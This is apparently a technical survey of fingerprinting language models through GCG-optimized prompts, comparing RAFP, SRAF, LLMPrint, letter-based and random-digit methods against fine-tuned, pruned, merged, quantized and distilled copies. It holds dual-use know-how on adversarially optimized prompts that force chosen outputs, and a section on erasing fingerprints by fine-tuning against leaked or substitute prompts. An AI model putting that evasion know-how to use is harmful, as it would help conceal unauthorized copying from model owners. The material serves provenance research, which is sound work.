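Yang and colleagues did not test the random-digit method on three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because the GCG search "fails to converge" on these models. They do not describe what they tried. An owner could perhaps choose one chain of reasoning in advance and search for a string that makes both the chain and the answer likely, but that target would be much longer and harder to reach.

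No published test appears to have measured how often a prompt optimized on a reasoning model elicits the target while that model is reasoning, and the other evidence is indirect. Jin and colleagues told Orca-2 and Mistral-7B-OpenOrca to skip their step-by-step reasoning, so those hit rates do not show how well the prompts work when a model reasons. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. It gave 11% of the random-digit targets, 24% of the wrong answers and 90% of the letters. They do not say whether the model reasoned during the test, and the letter prompts asked for a single capital letter.

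## Optimizing over rare prompts and several versions of the model

An owner who optimizes a prompt on a single copy of the reference model cannot tell how well it will work after another company fine-tunes or prunes that model. With access to the weights, the owner can also make altered copies and search for one prompt that elicits the target answer from all of them. Tsai et al. and Wang et al. both build prompts this way. Tsai et al. also expect fine-tuning to have little effect on how a model responds to text unlike anything in its training data, so they start from text to which the model assigns extremely low probability.

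### How RAFP builds a prompt

The RAFP method (originally called RoFL) uses the model's own reply to an improbable string as the target answer. The string has 32 tokens, some random and the rest drawn from the 2,000 to which the reference model gives the lowest probability of coming next. The model generates the reply, about nine tokens long, by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

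At this point the string already works on the reference model, at least under the chat template that produced the reply. GCG then adjusts the string so that it also works on fine-tuned copies and under other system prompts. The search minimizes the total loss

L(x) = Σₘ Σₕ −log pₘ(y | h[x]),

where x is the string, y is the target answer, m runs over the reference model and its fine-tuned copies, h runs over the templates, and h[x] is the string wrapped in template h. The cost grows with every version, since three models under two templates need six forward passes for each candidate string.

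Requiring 20 successes before the search stops should favour strings that give the target a clear lead over other replies.

### Tests on fine-tuned copies

Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned four reference models on each of five datasets, once by updating every weight and once with LoRA. The datasets were ShareGPT conversations, the Natural Instructions collection of language tasks, Dolly, programming exercises and the multilingual OpenAssistant conversations. The table gives the average hit rate over the five datasets.

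| Models used in the search | Fine-tuning before the test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model only | None | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Reference model only | All weights | 93.5% | 84% | 76% | 100% |
| Reference model only | LoRA | 100% | 92% | 80% | 100% |
| With one fine-tuned copy | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With one fine-tuned copy | All weights | 96% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
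| With one fine-tuned copy | LoRA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| With two fine-tuned copies | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With two fine-tuned copies | All weights | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| With two fine-tuned copies | LoRA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These averages, calculated here from the result for each dataset, differ slightly from the published ones, several of which seem to include the original model as a sixth case. The samples are small. Tsai and colleagues report ten prompts per model, but one hit rate is 87.5%, which is impossible with ten prompts if each counts once. The fine-tuned copies used in the search came from the same five datasets as those in the tests, so some of the near-perfect rates may be for models already used in the search.

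Prompts from a standard GCG search for a target fixed beforehand have far lower hit rates after fine-tuning, averaging 23% to 63%, but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. The same prompts drew the target from the original models only 25% to 80% of the time, so they kept 75% to 93% of their effect. Implanted fingerprints lost more of theirs. Those that Tsai and colleagues trained into all the weights worked every time before fine-tuning and 50% to 68% of the time after it.

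In a harder test, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on ShareGPT, then Natural Instructions, then Dolly, none of which had been used in the prompt search. Prompts optimized with one or two fine-tuned copies still worked every time after all three stages. For prompts optimized on the reference model alone, the success rate fell from 100% to 88%, 75% and 62.5% after successive stages. Those figures match a set of eight prompts in which one more failed after each stage.

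Most changes at deployment lowered the hit rate less. Prompts optimized under the Llama 2 and Vicuna templates had hit rates of 80% to 100% under three other templates, and 70% to 100% after the model was fine-tuned on ShareGPT. They worked every time at temperatures up to 0.7 and slightly less often above 0.8. The hit rate also stayed high when the researchers stored each weight in 8 bits, but dropped considerably at 4 bits.

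Tsai and colleagues play down the loss at 4 bits because the model's MMLU score also fell sharply, which would make such a copy much less valuable. But many services run 4-bit models, and careful quantization to 4 bits need not reduce ability that much. In the *CTCC* retest, wrong-answer prompts for Llama 2 lost only ten percentage points at 4 bits.

### Tests on public models

The same researchers also tested nine public models derived from Llama 2 7B, whose makers used their own data, templates and training methods. For comparison, they ran ten of Jin and colleagues' wrong-answer prompts. If a model's replies varied between draws, they sent it each prompt five times and counted a hit if any reply matched.

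| Derived model | Wrong-answer prompts | RAFP, reference model only | RAFP, one fine-tuned copy | RAFP, two fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Llama2-Chinese-7B-Chat | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| ELYZA Japanese | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B Spanish | 30% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Meditron-7B | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Orca-2-7B | 30% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
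| Llama-2-7B-DPO v0.1 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B-DPO-Full | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 44% | 18% | 36% | 60% |

Without fine-tuned copies in the search, the rare prompts did much worse than the wrong-answer prompts, and five of the nine models never gave a target. This is surprising because the same kind of prompt kept at least 76% of its targets in the earlier table. The public models had probably changed more than the researchers' own copies, and most of them used unfamiliar templates.

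The scoring rule also puts RAFP at a disadvantage, because a RAFP reply has to match the recorded one exactly, whereas a wrong answer only has to convey "north". If a derived model reproduced each of nine tokens 83% of the time, it would reproduce the whole reply only 19% of the time, close to the average in the table. An owner who accepted partial matches might detect more derived models, but would have to remeasure how often unrelated models produce such matches.

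Adding two fine-tuned copies more than tripled the average, to 60%. RAFP then beat the wrong-answer prompts on six models and tied on two. It did worse only on Meditron, a medical model, which gave 20% of the RAFP targets and 60% of the wrong answers.

Tsai and colleagues count a derived model as identified if it gives at least one target. By that rule, the wrong-answer prompts and RAFP with two fine-tuned copies both identified all nine derived models. RAFP did better on the five unrelated models, which never gave any of its targets. With the wrong-answer prompts, two of those models, Mistral-7B v0.3 and an OpenAssistant model, each gave one of the ten wrong answers.

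The researchers also argue that the prompts are unique to one model because different models have different least likely tokens. They measured the overlap between two models' lists of these tokens by dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.002 for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but 0.43 for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which shared about 1,200 of the 2,000 tokens on each list. The tiny overlap with Llama 3 may largely reflect its different vocabulary. Models with similar vocabularies can evidently share many rare tokens, so the tests on unrelated models are better evidence of uniqueness than the choice of tokens.

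### The stability lemma

Tsai and colleagues support the use of rare prompts with a lemma that limits how much one step of fine-tuning can change the probability of the target. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning and examples in a prompt affect a model, gives an exact formula for such a step. A bound of the same kind follows from it:

|Δ log p(y | x)| ≤ η · |⟨f, d⟩| + ½ · β · η² · ‖d‖².

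The left side is the size of the change in the log-probability of target y after prompt x. On the right, the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient f is the direction of weight change that makes the target more likely fastest. The gradient d is the corresponding direction for the fine-tuning examples, and the step follows it. The inner product ⟨f, d⟩ is positive if the two directions largely agree, negative if they conflict and zero if they are perpendicular. The length of d is ‖d‖, and β is an upper bound on how sharply log p(y | x) curves along the step.

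The inner-product term is the change that would occur if log p(y | x) changed linearly, and the β term allows for curvature. The β term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so at the small rates common in fine-tuning it matters much less than the inner-product term, unless the inner product is nearly zero. The formula is for plain gradient descent. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which rescales the gradient before each step, and the inner product then has to include that rescaling.

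The inner product therefore mostly determines whether the prompt keeps working. Tsai and colleagues reason that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model handles common text, whose gradients have little in common with those of a rare prompt. They assume in their proof that the average inner product is near zero. Their argument depends mostly on this assumption about training data, because without it the bound would apply equally to any prompt.

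The other gap is between one step and a whole training run, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps. A small bound on each step allows either a large or a small total change. Suppose each step lowers log p(y | x) by 0.001. After 2,000 steps it has fallen by 2, and the target's probability is less than a seventh of what it was. If the changes instead had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.045, a change in probability of less than 5%.

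A bound on the log-probability can also hide a loss of margin. If the target has a probability of 99%, a fall of 0.001 in its log-probability reduces the probability only to 98.9%. But its log-odds fall by about 0.1, and 46 steps that each lowered the log-odds by that much would bring the probability down to 50%.

Two studies suggest that small changes would tend to add up if the inner product had a consistent sign. Both examine a measure of how strongly training on one example affects a model's output on another. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the overall pattern of these effects across pairs of texts keeps a similarity above 0.99 to its starting pattern during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found similar stability in a much simpler setting, a model trained on images of handwritten digits, where the similarity of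 two inputs, measured by the model's gradients, changed relatively little during training. If fingerprints show the same stability, fine-tuning data that weakens a fingerprint at the start will probably keep weakening it, though more slowly once the model has learned most of the new data. Neither study tested optimized gibberish, where the pattern might be less stable.

This may explain why Jin and colleagues' prompts lost about a third of their hits early on, after fine-tuning on 800 examples. Those prompts pair a strange prefix with an ordinary question. Fine-tuning on helpful answers trains a model to answer such questions correctly, so its gradients are likely to conflict with the gradient for the wrong answer. The lemma assumes near-zero alignment, which is implausible for these prompts, so the drop does not contradict it. The slower decline later in that run also fits this explanation,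 since the gradients shrink as the model learns the new data.

A prompt made entirely of rare tokens avoids that conflict, because no ordinary example trains the model to give a different answer to it. But the prompt still appears inside a chat template, and the reply may consist of common words, so fine-tuning that changes how a model begins all its replies could change this one too. The results for prompts optimized on the reference model alone suggest that this happens. Those prompts elicited their targets steadily less often over three rounds of fine-tuning, and five public models gave none of the targets. A direct test would compute the inner product for both kinds of prompt on the same fine-tuning data and track their hit rates through the same run.

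Wu and colleagues' limit on how much log-odds a derived model loses does not explain why a prompt should keep working. But they measured it on actual derived models, so it covers a complete training run rather than the one step that the lemma covers.

### Adding a pruned copy

If searching over several versions of the model accounts for most of RAFP's durability, it should also help prompts that contain ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues tested this with SRAF, which they first released in 2025 as RAP-SM and revised in 2026. SRAF keeps Jin and colleagues' questions and wrong answers and adds a string of 64 optimized tokens, laid out as a Markdown table to look less suspicious. Its search minimizes the same kind of loss as RAFP's, but averages it over all model versions and templates instead of summing it, which does not change which string is best.

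The version that worked best overall used two models, Llama-2-7B and a copy of it that other researchers had pruned to 2.7 billion weights. It also used two templates, a standard chat format and the bare question. Wang and colleagues applied the same joint search to the original wrong-answer prompts, so the table compares it with a single-model search for both kinds of string.

| Derived model | SRAF strings, one model | SRAF strings, joint search | Original wrong-answer prompts | Wrong-answer prompts, joint search |
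|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 14% | 56% | 52% | 84% |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 8% | 60% | 28% | 72% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0% | 12% | 20% | 44% |

Joint search raised the hit rate in every row, and by more than 50 percentage points for SRAF strings on the Chinese model. CodeLlama's hit rate was still only 12%, or six of 50 targets. The highest-scoring unrelated model produced four, so SRAF could hardly establish that CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

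The original wrong-answer prompts did better than SRAF strings both with and without joint search. On CodeLlama, they did better without joint search than SRAF strings did with it. An owner who cares only about recognizing derived models might therefore prefer to use joint search with the original prompts. But the comparison didn't include unrelated models, and joint search may make them give the wrong answers more often, as it did with SRAF strings.

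The rates for SRAF and RAFP cannot be ranked because the two teams tested different models and used different kinds of target. Tsai and colleagues report 80% for one Chinese version of Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues report 60% for another. Tsai and colleagues used about ten prompts and required an exact match, while Wang and colleagues used 50 questions with short wrong answers. The teams also fine-tuned, pruned and merged different sets of models.

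### Merging, pruning and system prompts

To test merging, Wang and colleagues combined Llama-2-7B with WizardMath-7B in eight ways. Strings found by including WizardMath in the search had a hit rate of 84% on one of the merged models. This approach works only if the owner can guess which models went into the merge. Strings found using two templates and no second model had a hit rate of 94% on another merge, and the full method did best overall. Since WizardMath is itself derived from Llama 2, these results do not show how well the strings would work after a merge with an unrelated model.

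The methods differed more clearly after pruning. When the Taylor method removed 5% of Llama-2-7B, strings optimized on the original alone had a hit rate of 14%. Adding the 2.7-billion-weight copy to the search raised this to 40%, and adding the two templates as well raised it to 72%. But at a higher pruning ratio, even the full method reached only 14%.

No string worked reliably after other kinds of pruning. The hit rate was almost zero after L1 or L2 pruning, which removes whole structures with the smallest weights, and negligible on two public pruned versions of Llama 2 that the search had not used. Strings optimized with a particular pruned model often worked well on that model, in one case 90% of the time, but not on others.

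Across nine system prompts, the full joint search raised the average hit rate to 86%, from 26% with strings optimized on one model. For a tax adviser prompt, the hardest case, the rate rose from 18% to 72%. Part of the improvement came from the pruned copy, because two templates alone reached only 44%. Optimizing against a second set of weights apparently also made the string less dependent on the surrounding text.

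The nine system prompts have the same roles as those of Gubri and colleagues, but the wording that Wang and colleagues print is much milder. Their tax adviser is told to help with tax questions and to make clear that the information is general, while Gubri and colleagues' version was told to refuse all other questions. A high hit rate under the milder prompt is therefore no evidence that the method can get an answer from a service that refuses questions outside its subject.

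The strings also worked less often when characters were missing. When the researchers randomly deleted 5% of the characters, the full method's hit rate was 26%, and at 10% it was zero. A service that cleans up or truncates unusual text could therefore defeat the test without detecting the fingerprint.

### Newer and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B and Ministral-3-8B, searching separately on each. The table gives the hit rates of models derived from these two base models.

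| Versions used in the search | Qwen2.5-14B Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B Coder | Qwen2.5-14B Math | Ministral-3-8B Instruct | Ministral-3-8B Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 18% | 22% | 24% | 18% |
| Base model, two templates | 42% | 30% | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Base and instruction-tuned models | 70% | 36% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Base and pruned models | 50% | 42% | 46% | 42% | 40% |
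| Base and pruned models, two templates | 78% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 68% |

The full method scored highest in every column, even on the two Instruct models, where the method in the third row had used the tested model in its search. The pruned copy and the templates also increased each other's effect. On the Coder model, the pruned copy alone added 24 points and the templates alone added 12, but together they added 44.

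This is weaker evidence that the second model has to be pruned. On the three models that no search used (Coder, Math and Reasoning), using the pruned copy gave an average of 43% and using the instruction-tuned model gave 41%, a difference too small to mean much. The table has no row for the instruction-tuned model with two templates, which might have done as well as the winner.

In a smaller run on Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the hit rate from 28% to 72% on the instruction-tuned version and from 36% to 84% on a merged mathematical version. It also reached 78% on a pruned version, but the search used that same model, so the result does not show that the string works on other pruned copies.

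Yang and colleagues could not get a GCG search to converge on reasoning models. Here the search ran on Ministral's base model and a pruned copy of it, and the strings still made the reasoning version produce 68% of the targets. An owner who has the base model may therefore be able to fingerprint reasoning models derived from it without searching on them. This would not help an owner who has only the reasoning model, and the hit rate could be lower when the model reasons at length before it answers.

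### Why a pruned copy might help

On Llama 2, a second model less similar to the reference model seemed to work better than a close relative, even though a string that works on the reference model is already likely to work on a close relative. Wang and colleagues measured similarity using the models' weights, with identical models scoring 1. Searching with WizardMath-7B, which scored close to 1, produced strings with an average hit rate below 10% on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Searching with the pruned 2.7-billion-weight copy, which scored about 0.6, gave an average of about 22%.

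Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning forces the string to rely on features that the whole model family shares, but they have no theory that establishes this. A simpler possible explanation is that a near-duplicate of the original model barely constrains the search further, while a more distant relative rules out strings that depend on details of the original weights. If the second model is too distant, the search may find no string at all, as happened with the unrelated EvoLLM.

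Distance cannot be the whole explanation, since strings optimized with some other heavily pruned copies worked mainly on those copies. The type of fine-tuning also seems to matter. Searching with a version of Llama 2 trained on financial text gave hit rates of 94% on that version, 36% on Vicuna, 46% on WizardMath and 40% on the Chinese model, but only 4% on CodeLlama. Searching with CodeLlama gave 80% on CodeLlama and did poorly on the financial model. An owner therefore has to choose the second model by trial, and should keep some derived models out of the search to test the result on.

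## Combining many small preferences into one test

Most of the prompts described so far aim for an answer that hardly any other model would give. Such an answer is strong evidence, but it often fails to appear after heavy fine-tuning or pruning. An owner can instead use more prompts, each of which only has to influence a narrow choice, such as "cat" or "dog". The owner then counts how many of the suspect model's choices match the reference model's.

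Suppose derived models match the reference model on 60% of such choices and unrelated models match it on 50%. With 20 prompts, the expected scores are 12 and 10, and chance typically moves a score by about two, so the groups overlap. With 300 prompts, the expected scores are 180 and 150, and chance typically moves a score by only about nine. The gap grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the random variation grows with the square root of that number. This works only if the prompts provide separate evidence, because 300 prompts that all depended on the same quirk would provide little more evidence than one.

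### Choosing between two words

LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, uses 300 pairs of words. Both words in a pair come from the same category, such as animals, fruits or occupations, and each must be a single token for the reference model. Every prompt is a request for a random word followed by a 20-token suffix, which GCG optimizes over 1,000 steps. LLMPrint uses only the first token of the reply.

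Let z⁺ be the reference model's score for the word it should prefer, z⁻ its score for the other word, and d = z⁺ − z⁻ the margin between them. The first part of the loss is meant to make the preference unique to the reference model:

L_u = −log σ(d) + α · |d|,

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the probability of the preferred word if the model could choose only between these two. The first term rewards a stronger preference, and the second penalizes a large margin. For α up to 0.5, they balance at

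d = log((1 − α)/α).

With α = 0.1, the preferred word ends up nine times as likely as the other. With the default of α = 0.5, the balance point is d = 0, where the two words are equally likely.

Aiming for a near-tie makes sense because a close choice depends on fine details of the weights, which an unrelated model does not share. But a small change to the weights can reverse that choice. In the experiments, very small values of α, which allow large margins, produced more false positives, and very large values made the test miss more derived models.

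The second part of the loss is meant to make the preference robust by keeping other tokens out of the way:

L_r = max(0, log Σₖ e^(zₖ) − z⁺),

where k runs over every token except the two words. This term is zero once the preferred word is at least as likely as all those other tokens together. The search minimizes L_u + β · L_r, with β = 1 by default. A prompt that gives "cat" a probability of 40%, "dog" 35% and everything else 25% would have an L_r of zero and a margin of 0.13. While L_r is above zero, it pushes up only the preferred word, which probably helps to break the tie in that word's favour.

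The test needs to compare two words to distinguish derived models from unrelated ones. With a single target word on Llama-3-8B, it detected 98.9% of derived models but also flagged 86.3% of unrelated ones. Drawing the word pairs at random from the whole vocabulary lowered the detection rate from 95.6% to 80.0%, because one word was often so much more likely than the other that no suffix could balance them.

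### Testing with and without probabilities

Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. With these services, the owner can send each prompt once and see which of the two words has the higher probability. Access to only the top 20 tokens gave nearly the same results as access to all of them.

If the service returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts how often each word comes first. The result for any one prompt is still noisy. In the example above, "cat" would tie or lead in only about 74% of such 100-reply samples. The whole test takes 30,000 queries.

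The owner then calculates the share of pairs on which the suspect and reference models agree. To set the passing score, the researchers measured this share for 13 unrelated models and added 1.64 standard deviations to the average. If the scores of unrelated models are normally distributed, about 5% of such models would pass. But 13 models give only a rough estimate of the average and spread, and they include GPT-2 and several other small, old models that may not resemble a modern suspect.

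The main test covered five reference models and the models derived from them, of which 463 were post-trained (fine-tuned or otherwise trained further) and 230 were quantized. The researchers later added two larger reference models, Phi-4-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and their derived models. The table shows the share of derived models that the test detected.

| Reference model | Post-trained, with probabilities | Quantized, with probabilities | Post-trained, text only | Quantized, text only |
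|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.6% | 87.5% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 96.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 89.7% |

The false positive rate was zero in most of these tests, including all those on the two larger models, and never exceeded 1.5%. These rates come from hundreds of models unrelated to the one being tested, but all are variants of the study's other reference models. They therefore derive from only four or five separate base models, and a model from another developer could behave differently.

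Two other results are hard to explain. First, unrelated models disagreed with the reference model on 86% of pairs on average, compared with 40% for derived models, even though a model that chose at random would disagree on only half. The software may count a reply with neither word as a disagreement, in which case the test partly measures whether a model follows the prompt. Second, doubling the number of queries per prompt to 200 raised the false positive rate to 9.3%. The researchers attribute this to chance agreement, but more queries should bring the results closer to those of the probability-based test, which had almost no false positives. The cause could be that the passing score was based on only 13 models.

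Another test checked whether LLMPrint merely detects differences between tokenizers. It used only pairs of words that are single tokens for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the detection rates stayed between 87% and 98%.

Yang and colleagues could not get a random-digit search to converge on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. LLMPrint avoids this difficulty because its search uses only the probabilities of the first token after the prompt, before any chain of reasoning. But if a service hides the reasoning and shows only the final answer, the owner could not see the token that the search had optimized, so these detection rates would not apply.

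Most of the derived models that LLMPrint missed had lost general ability. On whichever of three standard benchmarks each had declined most, they scored an average of 5 to 22 percentage points below their reference model, depending on the reference model and the type of access. The researchers attribute the misses to this damage rather than to a flaw in the fingerprints. But a model adapted to one profession can score lower on general benchmarks and still be valuable, so this explanation would reassure only an owner concerned solely with general-purpose copies.

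### Choosing an unlikely letter

Wu and colleagues call their single-letter method Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting. It combines features of the two designs, since each prompt has a fixed target answer but a single correct letter is weak evidence. The prompt is counterfactual in that it makes the model choose a letter it would otherwise almost never choose.

The full name of Γ, their measure of a prompt's strength, is the source-model counterfactual margin. Let ℓ₀ be the target letter's log-odds on the reference model without the optimized string, and ℓ₁ its log-odds with the string. Then

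Γ = min(ℓ₁, −ℓ₀).

Taking the smaller of the two values means that a strong string can't make up for a badly chosen letter. If the model already favoured the letter, ℓ₀ would be positive and Γ would be negative, no matter how well the string worked.

Suppose the reference model answers a question with B 90% of the time, A 5%, C 3% and D 2%. D is the least likely letter, so it becomes the target, with

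ℓ₀ = log(0.02/0.98) = −3.89.

The search then finds a string that raises the probability of D to 95%:

ℓ₁ = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

Γ is therefore 2.94. If the search continued until D reached 98%, ℓ₁ and Γ would both be 3.89. Continuing to 99% would raise ℓ₁ to 4.60 but leave Γ at 3.89, because the original probability of 2% limits it. To get a larger margin, the owner would need a question with a less likely target.

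The search optimizes the probability of the next token, which may differ from how often the full reply contains the right letter. So after stopping the search early, the owner recalculates Γ from the letters the model actually gives.

### When the two groups separate

Γ describes only the reference model. The limits that Wu and colleagues set for other models depend on two budgets: ε_D, the most log-odds that a derived model may lose, and ε_I, the most by which an unrelated model's log-odds with the string may exceed the reference model's without it. In terms of σ, the limits are

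derived model: p ≥ σ(Γ − ε_D),

unrelated model: p ≤ σ(ε_I − Γ).

Since σ always rises with its input, the lowest possible hit rate for derived models exceeds the highest possible one for unrelated models when Γ − ε_D > ε_I − Γ, or

2Γ > ε_D + ε_I.

For the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the budgets that covered 90% of cases were 2.97 and 3.98. With these budgets, Γ must exceed 3.48, so the target's probability must rise from below 3% to above 97%.

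In the example, the string that raises D to 95% is too weak to guarantee that the test separates derived models from unrelated ones, because derived models would choose D at least 49% of the time and unrelated models at most 74%. With a string that raises D to 98%, derived models would choose D at least 72% of the time and unrelated models at most 52%, a gap of about 20 points, provided that the stronger string does not also increase ε_I.

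The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the limits describe the worst case within each budget and most models do better. Prompts with a smaller Γ can still separate the groups in practice.

An owner cannot check the condition for a real suspect without the suspect model's log-odds, and the service returns only text. The owner also does not know which budget applies, because that depends on whether the suspect is derived, which is what the test is meant to determine. Budgets measured on known models are only a guide, because another company may have changed its copy more than the makers of those models did. Even among the known models, one combination in ten exceeded each budget. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the formula as proof that a suitable passing score can exist, and advise owners to fix the actual score in advance and, where possible, calibrate it on separate models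 known to be unrelated.

### The comparison by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues compared their letter prompts with random-digit prompts, wrong-answer prompts and ZeroPrint, a method introduced in *Reading Between the Lines*, on four reference models. ZeroPrint needs no target answer. It makes small changes to the wording of ordinary queries, measures how the meaning of the replies shifts, and compares the pattern of shifts between models. The table gives the AUC of each method.

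| Reference model | Letters | Random digits | Wrong answers | ZeroPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.789 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.825 | 0.891 |
| Average | 0.986 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.913 |

The letter prompts did best or tied for best on every model. But the researchers who designed them also ran the other three methods, and had more reason to tune their own. The task also put the random-digit method at a disadvantage, because Gubri and colleagues built it for identity checks that should reject fine-tuned copies.

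The exact figures also depend on which models are included. For wrong-answer prompts on Mistral, the scores listed for individual models give an AUC of 0.89 instead of 0.825, apparently because the list omits two of the unrelated models.

An AUC of 1.00 can come from a small gap between the two groups. Here, they differed by only one or two of the 20 letter prompts, or 5 to 10 percentage points.

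| Reference model | Lowest hit rate of a derived model | Highest hit rate of an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 40% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 25% | 20% |

No single passing score would work for all four. A score of 30% would separate descendants from unrelated models for Qwen3-1.7B Instruct. With the same score, all seven unrelated models in the list would be wrongly identified as descendants of the base version, and a Mistral descendant trained on clinical text would be missed. AUC doesn't show this problem because it compares models only with others tested on the same prompts. An owner needs a passing score before testing the suspect, and the gaps are so narrow that one changed answer could reverse the result.

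Llama-3-8B itself missed seven of the 20 targets, and its descendants' scores overlapped with those of unrelated models. The descendants averaged 45% and the unrelated models 29%, but four unrelated models reached 35%, or seven targets. An Italian version of Llama-3-8B gave only six target answers, and a pruned version gave seven. The random-digit prompts had a hit rate of 89% on the pruned version, enough to identify it easily, but they worked poorly on several other descendants. Since the methods fail on different models, an owner might do better by combining them.

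### Merged models and a distilled student

A test that adds up small preferences should work well on merged models, since a merged model may keep some of the reference model's preferences even if it loses others. LLMPrint detected 64 of 70 public merges that included Llama-3-8B (91%). These merges are a more varied test than the single merge on which Wu and colleagues found letter prompts stable. On that merge, the AUCs of wrong-answer prompts and ZeroPrint varied unpredictably.

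Wu and colleagues also tested distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on another's answers. They asked Mistral-7B v0.3 ordinary multiple-choice questions, collected 2,472 valid answers and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. The training data included no fingerprint prompts, and the student contains none of Mistral's weights. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 69%, and its agreement with Mistral rose from 49% to 68%.

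With letter prompts built on Mistral, the AUC rose from 0.31 before this training to 0.88 after it. The AUC stayed at 0.50 for random digits, fell from 0.06 to zero for wrong answers, and fell from 0.56 to 0.25 for ZeroPrint. There was only one student, so its AUC is the share of unrelated models that it outscored, with ties counting half. The values are consistent with a comparison against eight unrelated models, where 0.88 means that the student outscored seven.

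Wu and colleagues conclude that the student inherited the fingerprint, but it may instead have learned the format of the test. Its training consisted of answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, which is what the fingerprint prompts require. Before training, Llama-2-7B may have given more invalid replies, which count as misses. A second student, trained on the same questions with another model's answers, would show how much of the increase came from Mistral. Without that control, the result is weak evidence that letter prompts can detect distillation.

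If they can, they also test for something different from the other lineage checks. A distilled student is not a copy of the original model's weights, so an owner who relied on the test could accuse a company of copying the weights when it had only trained on the model's answers.

### Training the preferences away

A company that knows about a fingerprint can try to erase it from its copy of the model. The LLMPrint paper simulates this on models derived from Llama-3-8B that the test had previously detected. When the attacker knew all the prompts and word pairs and fine-tuned each model to reverse the preferences, the test no longer detected any of the models.

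An attacker who knew the request and the search settings, but not the word pairs, could lower the detection rate to 16.7% by building 300 substitute prompts and training against them. If the attacker knew only the general method, and used a similar request and different settings, the rate stayed at 96.7%. The paper publishes its request and settings, and reusing them would let any attacker run the more effective attack, so an owner should write a private request.

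Wu and colleagues assumed that half of the letter prompts had leaked. Fine-tuning on the leaked prompts eventually stopped the model from giving the target answers to them, but it still gave some of the target answers to the others. Versions that split the optimized string into several pieces kept more of the signal. A large set of prompts can therefore remain useful after a partial leak, as long as the attacker cannot produce good substitutes for the unleaked prompts.

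### Independent comparisons

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest independent test of any of these methods in *SoK*, using LeaFBench, a benchmark they built. They compared each of 13 reference models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 149 models, for a total of 1,937 pairs. The only optimized-prompt method they tested was random digits.

Random digits had an AUC of 0.712, the highest of the four methods that need only a suspect model's text. LLMmap had 0.632. However, when the researchers set the passing scores so that only 1% of unrelated models would pass, random digits detected 22.7% of derived models, the lowest share of the four. The best method at that level, a statistical test of whether two models' outputs have the same distribution, detected 35.6%. That test would therefore suit an owner who wants to avoid false accusations better than random digits, despite its lower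 AUC.

Methods that inspect the weights did far better, with AUCs of up to 0.995. If a suspect model's weights are public, an owner has little reason to rely on prompts.

The AUC of random digits depended strongly on the reference model, ranging from 0.50 to 0.71 for base models and from 0.78 to 0.89 for instruction-tuned ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. The mix of suspects may also contribute, because turning a base model into a chatbot changes its weights, while changing an instruction-tuned model's system prompt does not.

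The choice of reference models may explain why other comparisons disagree. On the three instruction-tuned models that Yang and colleagues tested, random digits averaged an AUC of 0.84 and ZeroPrint 0.78. Wu and colleagues had earlier found the opposite order, but three of their four reference models were base models, and random digits did best on the fourth. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every kind of suspect.

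LLMPrint reports much worse results for random digits. With Mistral-7B v0.3 as the reference model, the method detected 65.0% of post-trained models but also flagged 56.9% of unrelated ones. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding of no hits from unrelated models with prompts built on the same model. The passing rule may explain the difference. LLMPrint used three-digit targets, and if one hit were enough to pass, a model guessing at random would have about a 50% chance of passing after 700 replies.

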